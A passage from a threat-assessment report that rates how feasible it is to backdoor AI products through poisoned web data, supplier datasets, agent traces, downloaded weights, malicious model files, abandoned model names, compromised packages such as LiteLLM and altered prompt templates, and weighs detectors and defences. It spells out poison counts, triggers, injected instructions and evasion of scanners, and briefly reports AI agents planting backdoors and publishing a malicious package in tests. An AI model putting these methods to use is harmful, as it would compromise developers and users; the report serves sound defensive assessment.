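| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialized: 4 | Specialized: 4 |
| Sum and rating | 4, high | 12, high | 12, high |

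Expired domains get the fewest points because the attacker needs only a published index, a small budget and an ordinary server. Carlini and colleagues assume a relatively unskilled attacker, so an assessor could lower expertise to layman without changing the rating. This route works only if the model was trained on data from such an index and the developer downloaded the data after the attacker took over the domain. The assessor can rule it out if the developer checked every file against a hash from the time of collection.

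For Wikipedia, the window is rated moderate because each edit lasts only briefly but the time of the snapshot is known. The 4 points for equipment cover the many accounts and connections needed to make thousands of edits in a day. An attacker who wants to change only a few articles could do without them, and the sum would fall from 12 to 8. If the developer used a delayed or randomised snapshot, the window would be rated difficult and the sum would rise from 12 to 18, which is medium.

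An attacker can easily post comments repeatedly, so the window of opportunity adds only 1 point, but automated posting at this scale also needs many connections. The rating depends heavily on how many samples the attack requires. An attacker could plausibly post 6,300 comments within a month. Posting the 12 million that the agent backdoor would require could well take several months, which raises elapsed time to 17 points and the total to 25, a feasibility rating of very low.

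## How feasible it is to plant a backdoor through suppliers' data or a downloaded model

Anyone can put text on the public web, but much of what a developer trains on comes from contractors, vendors and other developers. To plant a backdoor through these suppliers, an attacker has to be one, deceive one, or offer the developer a finished model that already contains the backdoor. The difficulty depends on the source.

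| Source | What the attacker must know | Whom the attacker must reach | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors who write or label samples | The instructions and the format | Whoever hires the contractors | Until the last delivery |
| Purchased datasets | What buyers want | The buyer, or the vendor's own sources | Until the sale, and again with each new edition |
| Recorded agent traces | What the agent sees and which actions it can take | Nobody, if the agent visits the attacker's page while recording | As long as the page is up and the recording continues |
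| Pretrained weights | What makes a model attractive | Any developer willing to download it | As long as the upload is up, and longer for copies |

An agent trace records what a software agent saw at each step and what it did next. Developers fine-tune agents on such traces. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers often have a powerful model, called the teacher, carry out the tasks and then train a cheaper model on its traces.

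Employees have the easiest access to private data. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme on backdoors, and its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), points out that insiders start with valid credentials and know the systems. Most of the insider cases it lists are thefts of code or trade secrets. The exception is an unconfirmed case at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, where an intern allegedly sabotaged a model's training by changing code. If that account is right, even a very junior employee had enough access to do this.

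A contractor usually sees only the instructions and a small part of the data, and loses access when the contract ends. That can still be enough to plant a backdoor. One of the attacks described below needed only 100 poisoned traces, which a contractor who writes 20 a day could finish in a working week.

### Three ways to poison an agent

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three attacks on agents that use tools. Some agents handled customer requests for a simulated online shop, and others carried out tasks on test websites. In the main experiments, the backdoor made the agent send private information to the attacker's server. The attacker knew what the agent could see and which actions it could take, but had no access to the developer's model or training program.

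#### Poisoned traces

In the first attack, the attacker poses as a data provider and supplies traces, a few of which contain a trigger followed by the malicious action. For the shop agent, the trigger was an ordinary-looking privacy notice in a customer's record. In the poisoned traces, the agent read the notice, sent the customer's details to an outside address, and then finished the task normally.

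The shop agents trained on about 4,000 samples. With 40 poisoned samples (1%) the backdoor never worked, with 80 it worked in 1% of tasks, and with 100 (2.5%) it worked in 97%. The web agents trained on about 45,000 samples. The smallest number of poisoned samples that had any effect was 225 (0.5%), and 454 (1%) gave a 99% success rate.

The web dataset is about eleven times as large as the shop dataset, but the attack needed only a few times as many poisoned samples. This fits the earlier finding that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the dataset. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and each web sample is a single step, while the shop samples come from complete conversations.

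The trigger's content mattered more than its length. With 5% of the web data poisoned, a 100-token passage about website accessibility set off the backdoor in 98% of tasks, while a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length did so in 8%. Larger models were no safer. With the same share of data poisoned, the backdoor worked in 47% of shop tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model and in more than 99% with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

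A backdoor can sometimes work even if the supplier doesn't know exactly what the buyer will use the traces for. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the shop traces and then tested the agents on airline bookings. The 7-billion-parameter model leaked data in 82% of those tasks, but the 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 1%.

#### A backdoored base model

In the second attack, the attacker publishes a model that already contains the backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data. Because the attacker controls all of the model's training before publication, they can use far more poison than a data supplier could hide. The researchers used 50% poison for the shop model and 25% for the web model.

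The backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, and its success rate stayed above 90% for the shop agents and at 100% for the web agents. The web result is more convincing because the researchers fine-tuned that model on a clean version of the same dataset they had poisoned. The shop agents got at most 5,000 clean samples and a learning rate one-tenth of that used to plant the backdoor. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a backdoor in a fine-tuned Llama model, but they needed about 100,000 clean samples.

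Reinforcement learning didn't remove the backdoor either. The researchers took a shop agent with 5% poison in its training data and rewarded it for completing clean tasks. Task success rose from 35% to 45%, but the backdoor still worked in more than 99% of triggered tasks. The reward depended only on completing the task, so the training didn't discourage the agent from leaking data along the way.

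#### A poisoned place of work

In the third attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, and the teacher follows them while recording traces, so the attacker never has to touch the dataset. In the web test, the hidden text told agents that the site would stay closed until they registered their user's goal at a certain address. Traces of teachers doing this went into the training data, although other models had checked the traces for quality.

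The poisoned share was 5% for the shop and 2.3% for the web. The agents obeyed the same instructions in 17% of shop tasks and 41% of web tasks before training, and in 100% and 92% after it. An attacker who can show this text to the finished agent would therefore sometimes succeed without poisoning anything.

This attack resembles placing text on the public web, but its inclusion probability is unknown. Boisvert and colleagues gave the teacher the instructions directly, so their experiment doesn't measure how often a teacher exploring real websites would come across an attacker's page. That rate depends on which sites the developer sends the teacher to.

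### Whether the developer would notice before release

#### Ordinary tests

A developer who checks only how well the agent does its job will probably see an improvement. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 23% of the shop tasks before fine-tuning and 35% after fine-tuning on data that was 5% poisoned.

Boisvert and colleagues write that poisoned models consistently match clean ones, but their appendix reports 42% for a clean model, six points more than for the poisoned one. This difference may be chance, since it is less than twice its standard error and shrinks to under three points at 50% poison. Even if it is real, a developer has no clean version of the model to compare with.

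Some malicious actions are much easier to notice than others. When the researchers made the web agent visit the attacker's site rather than leak data, it completed only 5% of its tasks. An assessor should therefore consider whether the agent can cause the harm and still complete its tasks.

#### Screening the training data

The researchers also ran four guard models, which are trained to recognise harmful content, over the poisoned traces. None was useful as an automatic filter against the first attack. The highest detection rate was 8%, and the model that achieved it also flagged 52% of the clean shop samples because they contained customers' addresses and card numbers.

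Another guard model, AprielGuard, flagged 3.2% of the poisoned web samples and 0.6% of the clean ones. In a dataset of 454 poisoned and 45,000 clean samples, these rates would produce about 14 correct alarms and 280 false ones. Deleting the flagged samples would leave the attack intact, but a person who read all 294 might well notice that 14 of them send data to the same unknown address. The study tested only automatic screening, so it doesn't show how well human review would work.

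Against the third attack, AprielGuard flagged 69% of the poisoned web samples with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues object that more than 370 poisoned samples would remain, which is above the 225 at which the first attack began to work. They assume that a developer would delete more than 800 samples containing the same hidden instructions without investigating. A developer who investigated even one could search for the instructions and remove the remaining samples.

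#### Scanning the weights

Someone who downloads a model has no training data to screen and can examine only the model itself. From 2020, IARPA's programme gave research teams collections of clean and backdoored models and scored how well their detectors told the two kinds apart. The best approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, and works well on small models if the detector can learn from similar ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computing but held up better as the models grew.

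In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones. The official test included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, each with one fixed phrase as its trigger and another as its response. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, but the result matters because an attacker whose product has many users can easily accept a less reliable backdoor.

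In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, less reliable backdoors barely affected the scores. The later detectors' trouble may therefore be specific to large language models. Reese and colleagues also found that detectors easily overfit to the models they were trained on and were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate. A developer checking a stranger's upload has no collection of similar models made by the same method.

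Backdoors are also harder to detect because clean models sometimes learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that a detector can flag as backdoors. These false alarms matter because most downloads are presumably harmless. If one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of backdoored models but also flags 5% of clean ones, only about one in 500 flagged models would be backdoored.

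The programme's evaluators trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on a language model's internal signals, and these usually recognised when a backdoor was active. This result is less useful than it looks, because the evaluators needed examples with the real trigger to train the probes, and an unsuspecting developer doesn't have them.

The defences tested in later work are still unreliable. In the second attack on agents, a defence that monitors changes in the weights caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless shop tasks and all of the harmless web tasks. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents a scanner that rates even clean models "suspicious", so it can't show that a downloaded model is safe. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that repeatedly feeds a model its own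 answers. The method exposed the backdoors in six models at rates between 0% and 7%, even though triggers made up 80% of the user messages in their training data.

A developer who finds a backdoor may still have to discard the model, since Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model.

#### What the proof of detection covers

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that any successful attack on a dataset leaves a detectable trace. The paper's test trains one model on a dataset known to be clean and another on a version that may be poisoned. For a given input, it finds which labels can't be ruled out under each model at a chosen error level ε, and flags the input if the two lists have no label in common.

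If the two datasets were independent samples of clean data, the lists would be disjoint with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)²

or just under 10% for ε = 0.05. An effective attack makes them disjoint on triggered inputs, because the clean model rules out the attacker's label and the poisoned model rules out every other label. The attacker can't avoid this without weakening the attack, however much computing power they have.

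The proof assumes that the developer has a clean reference dataset, that the order of its samples doesn't matter, and that the task is to choose from a fixed set of labels. It covers attacks that change existing samples but not those that add new ones, and it counts an attack as effective when the poisoned model is confident in the attacker's label by the test's own measure. Under these conditions, the proof guarantees detection at a rate better than guessing. On two sets of small images, the test did much better than this guarantee, with error rates close to those of the best existing method. But the researchers supplied the triggered images, whereas a developer would have to hope that the suspect data contain some.

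The test would suit the garage chain that sorts messages into "urgent" and "routine" if the chain kept an old dataset it trusts and an attacker altered some labels in a later copy. The test doesn't cover an agent that can write any command, a vendor's first delivery with no clean version to compare it with, or a downloaded model that comes without its data. An assessor shouldn't give credit for the proof in those cases.

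### How weak detection lengthens the attacker's window

An attacker's access through a supplier lasts until somebody exposes it, so its duration depends partly on the quality of the checks. Suppose a contractor poisons every monthly delivery, and each inspection has a probability *q* of exposing this. On average, the contractor gets caught at delivery number 1/*q*. With *q* = 0.5 this is the second delivery, but with *q* = 0.05 it is the twentieth, more than a year and a half after the first. Detection may take even longer, because a filter that can't recognise a particular trigger will probably miss it every time.

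Poisoned samples that nobody finds remain in the dataset when the developer trains the next model. A backdoored upload stays available to new users, and removing it from the site doesn't remove the copies users have already downloaded. The attacker only has to wait during this time, so it widens the window of opportunity without adding to elapsed time.

### Backdoors in published weights

No one has documented a case in which an attacker hid a behavioural backdoor in published weights and others then used those weights unknowingly. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". Researchers had also run the programme's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

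The known cases are either demonstrations or not clearly backdoors in a model's learned behaviour. In the PoisonGPT project, researchers showed that they could offer a tampered model under a name easily mistaken for a legitimate one. Criminals have uploaded model files that run malicious code when opened, but this involves no learned behaviour. A publisher may also train its own model to treat some topics differently. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests two Chinese models for possible censorship of political topics. Whether to call such behaviour a backdoor depends on the publisher's intentions, which a scan of the weights can't reveal.

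The absence of cases is some evidence that attackers have rarely used this route, but how strong it is depends on how well detectors work. Suppose an assessor thinks a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. If a scanner that catches 95% of backdoors finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.05%. If the scanner catches only 20%, the chance falls only to 0.8%. Users are also unlikely to find a backdoor by accident if its trigger is rare.

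The absence of cases is even weaker evidence about feasibility, since criminals may prefer malicious code, which takes effect as soon as the victim opens the file. An assessor could fairly use the lack of cases to argue that few attackers have wanted this route so far, but not to lower the feasibility rating.

### Factor levels for an insider, a supplier and an anonymous uploader

No published assessment scores these attackers either. The feasibility levels below use the strict time column and assume a backdoor like the ones in the agent experiments, with a trigger that the finished product will encounter in normal use or on a web page.

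| Factor | Insider | Supplier | Anonymous uploader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Confidential: 7 | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialized: 4 | Specialized: 4 |
| Sum and rating | 11, high | 12, high | 11, high |

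The insider is an employee who can already change the training data. The 7 points reflect how closely the company guards the information, even though this attacker has it. An assessor who gives no points for knowledge the attacker already has would get a sum of 4, and feasibility would still be high. If a second person must approve every change, and the company can show that this catches planted samples, the window of opportunity is rated difficult and the sum rises to 21, which makes feasibility low. An outsider who first has to get hired is a different attacker. The several months spent getting and keeping the job count as elapsed time, which brings the sum to 27 and makes feasibility very low.

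The supplier is an established vendor or someone who works for one. The vendor produces the honest data as part of its normal business, so only the work on the poisoned samples counts towards the rating. The equipment points include the hardware to rehearse the attack, since each fine-tuning run for the shop agents took five to six hours on eight data-centre processors. If the developer buys a dataset only once, the supplier can't try again, so the window of opportunity is moderate. The points then add up to 15, which makes the feasibility medium.

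An attacker who uploads a backdoored model doesn't need to reach a particular victim. Zhang and colleagues point out that people can alter downloaded models without an account and without a provider recording what they do, so the attacker is hard to trace. The expertise required may soon deserve fewer points, because *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) reports that a commercial language model planted backdoors in copies of public models by editing their weights, and that standard quality checks missed the backdoors.

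The uploader's high rating applies only to a developer who would build on a stranger's model. If the developer accepts weights only from established publishers and verifies that the files are theirs, the attacker might need more than six months of useful contributions to become one. That raises the sum to 26, which lowers the feasibility rating to very low. The assessor should then also rate an attack on the publisher's account or the site that hosts the files. Researchers at the security company Wiz gained unauthorised access to other people's models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, through weak separation between its customers.

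All three ratings also depend on what the agent can do. If it can't send data to an outside address, the leak in these experiments can't happen. The assessor then has to consider which other harmful actions a backdoor could trigger, such as deleting records or changing permissions.

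## How feasible it is to hide malicious code in model files and software packages

Malicious code runs when someone opens a model file, installs a package or starts the program that passes questions to the model. Unlike a learned backdoor, it doesn't have to survive training. It can also change the model's answers without changing its weights, in which case scanners that look for backdoors in weights can't find it.

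Image generators provide a clear example. They start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. You, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionHijack*, replaced the function that supplies the noise, as a malicious package could. With a sampling method that adds no further randomness, the picture *x* depends only on the weights θ, the starting noise *z* and the user's prompt *c*:

x = f_θ(*z*, *c*)

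An attacker who fixes *z* and guesses *c* therefore knows in advance what the generator will produce. In 100 trials on versions of Stable Diffusion, the output matched the attacker's picture exactly. Without knowing the prompt, the attacker could only make the output more like the chosen picture. The similarity was then 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for random noise, where 1 means identical.

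The paper calls the attack "inherently undetectable", but this is true only for checks on the model, its prompts and its pictures. Anyone who compares the installed package with a genuine copy can see the difference. The proposed defence, a hardware source of truly random numbers, protects only the noise, so a malicious package could still interfere with something else.

### Model files that run code

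Some model files use pickle, a Python format that stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. An instruction can call almost any function on the computer, including those that start other programs. Python follows the instructions in order, so an attacker's command can run before the weights have loaded, even if the rest of the file is damaged. A scanner that fails on a damaged file can miss a command that the victim's computer would run.

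The safetensors format stores only arrays of numbers and a description of them. Hive Security, a security blog, points out that the format is designed not to execute code, and recommends extra scrutiny for any model that isn't available in it. However, many models come with scripts alongside the weights, and a developer who runs those scripts is again exposed to malicious code. The weights in a safetensors file can also contain a backdoor learned during training.

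### Abandoned model names

Developers often fetch a model by a name that combines its author and title. If the author deletes their account, an attacker may be able to register the author's account name and upload a malicious model under the old title. Any program that still uses the model's old name then downloads the malicious one, much as a dataset's users download whatever an expired domain's new owner serves. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this attack "model namespace reuse".

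According to the security company Anvilogic, Unit 42 researchers demonstrated this with a model that a catalogue still offered after its author had deleted their account. The researchers registered the author's name and uploaded a replacement. When the catalogue's version was deployed, it opened a connection that let them run commands on the machine.

SecurityWeek explains that names can also become available after a transfer, which is harder to notice than a deletion. Downloads of a deleted model fail until an attacker uploads one under the old name, so the developer has a chance to investigate. After a transfer, the site redirects the old name to the new owner and downloads keep working. If somebody later deletes the old account and an attacker registers it, the attacker's model can replace the redirect without any error in between.

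Unit 42 informed Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but warned that the problem remains for any organisation that fetches models by name alone. A demonstration doesn't show how many developers would download a malicious replacement, or how long a real attacker could keep the name before somebody noticed.

### Poisoned releases of a popular package

Most software packages need other packages, called dependencies, and an installer fetches these automatically. Unless a developer specifies an exact version, the installer usually takes the newest one that the other packages allow. An attacker who publishes a malicious version of a popular package can therefore reach computers whose owners have never heard of the package.

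LiteLLM is a Python package that lets an application use models from many providers through one interface. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month. The package often runs on machines that hold the access keys for those models, which makes it an attractive target. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March and again in October 2026.

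#### The attack in March

The March attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for security problems. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces it to 19 March, when attackers changed Trivy's version labels to point to a malicious release. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without specifying a version. The altered scanner then stole the password-like token that allowed LiteLLM to publish on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. LiteLLM, the company behind the package, later said a shared build environment contributed to the attack.

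On 24 March, the attackers used the token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), so an audit of that code would not have found the malicious code. Both versions searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program used a particular part of LiteLLM, but FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* (2026) explains that the malicious code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even during installation.

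FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in its own product, discovered the attack by accident. According to the FutureSearch (2026) timeline, one of the company's computers downloaded version 1.82.8 six minutes after the upload because a code editor plug-in depended on LiteLLM. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (FutureSearch, 2026) describes how a bug made the malware start more and more copies of itself until the machine crashed. An engineer investigated with an AI coding assistant and reported the package. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

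Accounts of the exposure differ. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 47,000 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are the better basis for a rating because PyPI runs the registry and separates the time before the first report (1 hour 19 minutes) from the time PyPI then took to block the package (1 hour 12 minutes).

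PyPI also estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations automatically took the newest version. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes is about 780 a minute, or 46% of the normal rate. FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM (88%) allowed the malicious versions, so installing one of them could also install the malicious code.

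Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the same campaign to malicious releases of another package, telnyx, on 27 March. According to PyPI, such attacks spread when the malware steals publishing tokens from developers' machines and the attackers use them to poison more packages.

#### The attack in October

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. *LiteLLM*, an article in the German magazine IT-Administrator, lists signed packages, a private repository for releases, and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. These measures didn't prevent the next attack on 21 October, when the company's own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026).

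Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attacker used one engineer's GitHub account to change the release process and start the release, a second engineer's to approve it, and a third's to delete the records. LiteLLM suspected at the time that the attacker had found the engineers' access tokens in the logs of an internal system reachable from the internet. If so, one leak defeated several protections that looked independent. The company has since said that some of its early conclusions were wrong, so an assessor should treat these details with caution.

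The release was available on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. Help Net Security quotes an estimate of 23 million downloads a week, or about 2,280 a minute. If 40–50% of installations again took the newest version, the release had between 95,000 and 119,000 downloads from PyPI. This estimate excludes downloads of Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run.

| Release in 2026 | Time available | How somebody noticed |
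|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, 24 March | 2 h 32 min | A bug in the malware crashed a computer |
| telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2, 27 March | 3 h 42 min | Trusted reporters' alerts triggered an automatic block |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, 21 October | 1 h 44 min on PyPI; 2 h 34 min as a Docker image | Security companies spotted it within six minutes |

The six-minute figure comes from *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), on the Italian site TecnoAndroid. Users could still download the package from PyPI for more than an hour and a half after it was detected, so quick detection doesn't guarantee quick removal.

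Using fewer packages also reduces exposure. In May, another campaign published malicious versions of more than 170 packages in the npm registry and two on PyPI, including one from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM wasn't affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of through Mistral's package.

### Altered prompt templates

A deployed model usually has a wrapper program and a settings file that the wrapper reads. The wrapper puts the user's question into a prompt template and formats the model's answer. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studied whether an attacker could use these files to change a system's answers without modifying the model.

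Someone reading the files could easily spot a plain condition such as "if this setting is on, add this text". The researchers therefore split the condition between the two files. The wrapper contains a harmless-looking piece of text, called the marker, and the settings file contains two codes, *a* and *h*. The wrapper then checks both:

allowed = [HMAC_k(marker) = *a*] and [SHA-256(N(W)) = *h*]

HMAC calculates a code from a text and a secret key *k*, while SHA-256 needs no key. W is the wrapper's text, and N removes comments and extra spaces from it. If both codes match, the wrapper changes the model's finished answer. An inspector who opens the settings file sees only two meaningless codes, and any change to how the wrapper works switches the behaviour off.

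The condition worked as designed on all fifteen systems tested, which included open and commercial models, some of which could process images. For five recent models, the researchers measured how often the altered answer remained visible after various defences.

| Defence | Altered answer visible |
|---|---|
| None | 91–100% |
| Signatures that don't cover the wrapper or settings | 75–82% |
| Scan of the settings file | 73–80% |
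| Scan of the wrapper | 71–78% |
| PromptShield, which flags suspicious text | 68–76% |

The scans probably help less than these numbers suggest. The attack's success rate also fell with signatures that don't cover the altered files, though such signatures have no obvious way of stopping the attack. On every model, the scan of the settings lowered the success rate by exactly two percentage points more than these signatures did, and the scan of the wrapper by exactly four more. Most of the drop may therefore have other causes, such as how the test software processed the answers.

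The attack would barely show up in ordinary tests of the model's abilities. Accuracy in telling positive reviews from negative ones fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%. The researchers tested harmless changes, such as adding a notice or a disclaimer. These additions appeared every time, but reordering recommendations worked in only 17% of cases because many answers contained no suitable list.

The attack's feasibility depends on who carries it out, because the key *k* isn't in the published files and somebody has to supply it through the settings of the computer that runs the wrapper. An insider could do this, but an outsider who only uploads the files can't activate the behaviour on a stranger's machine. An outsider could instead use a simpler condition that needs no key, but that would make the attack easier to detect.

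Arif and colleagues propose a defence called TIF-BAH (Template Integrity Filter with Behavioral Attestation Header). The filter compares the wrapper with a trusted copy and blocks it if they differ, while the header records which wrapper ran and whether the hidden condition was met. Signing the wrapper and settings together with the model also blocks this attack. Both defences assume that the original was clean, which is false if the publisher is the attacker, because the trusted copy is then malicious too.

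### Hours of access compared with months

Automated build systems install new versions so quickly that the malicious packages were downloaded more than 119,000 times in the less than four hours they were available. The short window therefore didn't make this attack harder than poisoning the web pages in the earlier car example, which had to go unnoticed for 19 months.

Having a malicious release available only briefly mainly hinders an attacker who wants to reach a particular company. The earlier formula, *p* = *d* / *T*, applies here, where *d* is how long the release is available and *T* is the time between installations. If the company always installs the newest version, a release that lasts for two and a half hours is certain to reach an hourly build, but has an 11% chance of reaching a daily build and a 1.5% chance of reaching a weekly one.

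The harm can continue long after the attacker loses access. Stolen credentials work until their owner replaces them, even if the package is removed. Help Net Security reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed an archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. The October malware also installed a program that checked every hour for new code to run.

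Taking over an abandoned model name falls between these cases. The attacker's code runs as soon as someone loads the model, but the malicious replacement could stay in place until someone checks who owns the name.

### Factor levels and what defences change

No published assessment rates these routes. The levels below use the strict time column and assume a developer who has no defences, opens model files from strangers, fetches models by name and installs the newest packages at least once an hour. The wrapper in the table uses a simple condition without a secret key.

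| Factor | Stranger's model file | Abandoned model name | Altered wrapper | Popular package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
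| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Sum and rating | 3, high | 4, high | 4, high | 10, high |

A month is a cautious estimate for the package. Only five days passed between the changes to Trivy and the attack on LiteLLM, but the attackers must have needed time to prepare. Stolen tokens add no points for knowledge, because stealing them already counts under time and expertise.

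**Safer formats** raise the scores for elapsed time and expertise. If the developer accepts only safetensors files and runs no scripts that come with them, the attacker has to find a flaw in the program that reads the files. If that takes an expert up to six months, the sum for a stranger's model file rises from 3 to 23, which is a rating of low feasibility.

**Pinning** means accepting only one exact version. Pinning a model to a cryptographic hash stops an attacker who takes over an abandoned name, because the attacker's replacement has a different hash. Pinning also protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image in March. It fails if the developer pins only a label that the publisher can move to different code, because attackers can move the label too, as they did with Trivy. A list of version numbers isn't enough either, so PyPI recommends lock files that include a hash for every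 package. Pinning protects a developer only until the next update, and it has to cover the build tools as well as the product.

A waiting period makes updates safer. PyPI suggests setting the installer to ignore any version less than, for example, three days old. Every release in the table above lasted less than four hours, so a waiting period would change the window of opportunity to difficult and raise the sum for a popular package from 10 to 20, which means low feasibility. (A daily build without a waiting period would arguably get the same 10 points for its 11% chance of infection, so the scale doesn't show how much more protection the waiting period gives.) The waiting period works only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime, and in March that depended on a company that had installed it immediately. It also delays urgent security fixes. Two common update tools, Dependabot and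 Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default, and an assessor should check this setting.

Signing proves where a release came from, but it doesn't prove that the release is harmless. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived ones and lets users check whether a release went through the project's normal process. If LiteLLM had used it before March, the direct uploads would have stood out. In October, the attacker took over the normal process, so the malicious release was signed like any other. Signed releases alone are therefore not a good reason for an assessor to raise the sum for a popular package.

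**Scanning** should earn points only if the developer can show that it catches this kind of attack before the code runs. A scanner is also another program that attackers can compromise. LiteLLM ran the security scanner Trivy where it could read the project's publishing token, and attackers stole the token through it. Running scanners on a separate machine that holds no secrets is safer.

AI agents may reduce the points assigned for expertise. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that AI agents in misconfigured tests had published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems. If such agents let a proficient attacker do an expert's work, the sum for a popular package with a three-day waiting period falls from 20 to 17, and the attack's feasibility rises from low to medium.

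## A complete rating of one product, and how to check it

The invented product is an assistant that answers drivers' questions about their car, including questions about dashboard photos. It runs on the car maker's servers, and four of its parts come from outside the company.

- Language model: the car maker will fine-tune the next release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The publisher collects its web text, including Wikipedia, in June.
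- Image encoder: this program turns a picture into numbers that the language model can use. A supplier trains it on a public index of web images and downloads the images in March.
- Fine-tuning data: a contractor's staff write 4,000 sample conversations and deliver them all in May.
- Software packages: the servers rebuild the assistant's software every hour with the newest public versions.

The assessor rates the design in January, and the cars go on sale in June of the following year. The threat is that a driver asks whether it's safe to continue with the red brake warning light on, and the assistant wrongly says yes. Pickford and colleagues rate impact separately for safety, finances, operation and privacy, and use the highest of the four. The safety impact is severe because a brake failure can kill people.

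The attacker has no deadline and is not targeting a particular car. The attacker has inside access only in the contractor path, as one of the contractor's writers. Drivers trigger the behaviour themselves, so the attacker needs no access to a car.

### Scores for the five paths

*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* warns that rating a whole tree of possible attacks at once is often unreliable, so the assessor scores each path separately.

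**Web comments.** The attacker posts short texts in which an unusual but natural phrase about brakes comes before advice to keep driving. The attacker has to post about 6,300 to get 250 into the training data. A program can post them within a month (4 points), and a proficient person can write the program (3). The web archive and typical filters are public (0). The attacker can replace deleted comments before the June crawl, so the window of opportunity is easy (1). Posting on this scale takes many accounts and connections, which count as specialized equipment (4).

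Nobody has tested how many samples this behaviour needs. The assessor starts from 250 because there is no evidence that the model resists the attack.

**An expired domain.** The attacker searches the image index for captions containing "fuel", buys expired domains that hosted about 1,000 of those pictures, and replaces the pictures with photos of the brake warning light. The encoder learns to associate the light with fuel, so the assistant tells the driver to fill up soon. The attack takes less than a week (1) and requires a proficient attacker (3). The index is public (0), and an ordinary server is enough (0). Ansys' *Risk Graph*, a manual for a rating tool, describes unlimited access as available over a public network with no time limit. Here access ends with the March download, and somebody else may buy the domains first, so the window of opportunity is rated easy (1) rather than unlimited.

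**Wiki edits.** Getting 250 altered articles into a Wikipedia snapshot takes about 3,850 edits. The attacker can prepare them within a week (1) and must be proficient (3). The snapshot schedule is public (0). Each edit survives only briefly, but the attacker knows when to make it, so the window of opportunity is moderate (4). The edits need many accounts and connections (4).

**The contractor's data.** One of the writers adds 100 conversations that contain the phrase and the wrong advice. At 20 a day, this takes a working week (1). The writer has to be proficient in machine learning (3) and needs instructions that the contractor and the car maker share only with each other, which makes them restricted (3). There is one delivery on a known date, so the window is moderate (4). To rehearse the attack, the writer rents data-centre processors (4).

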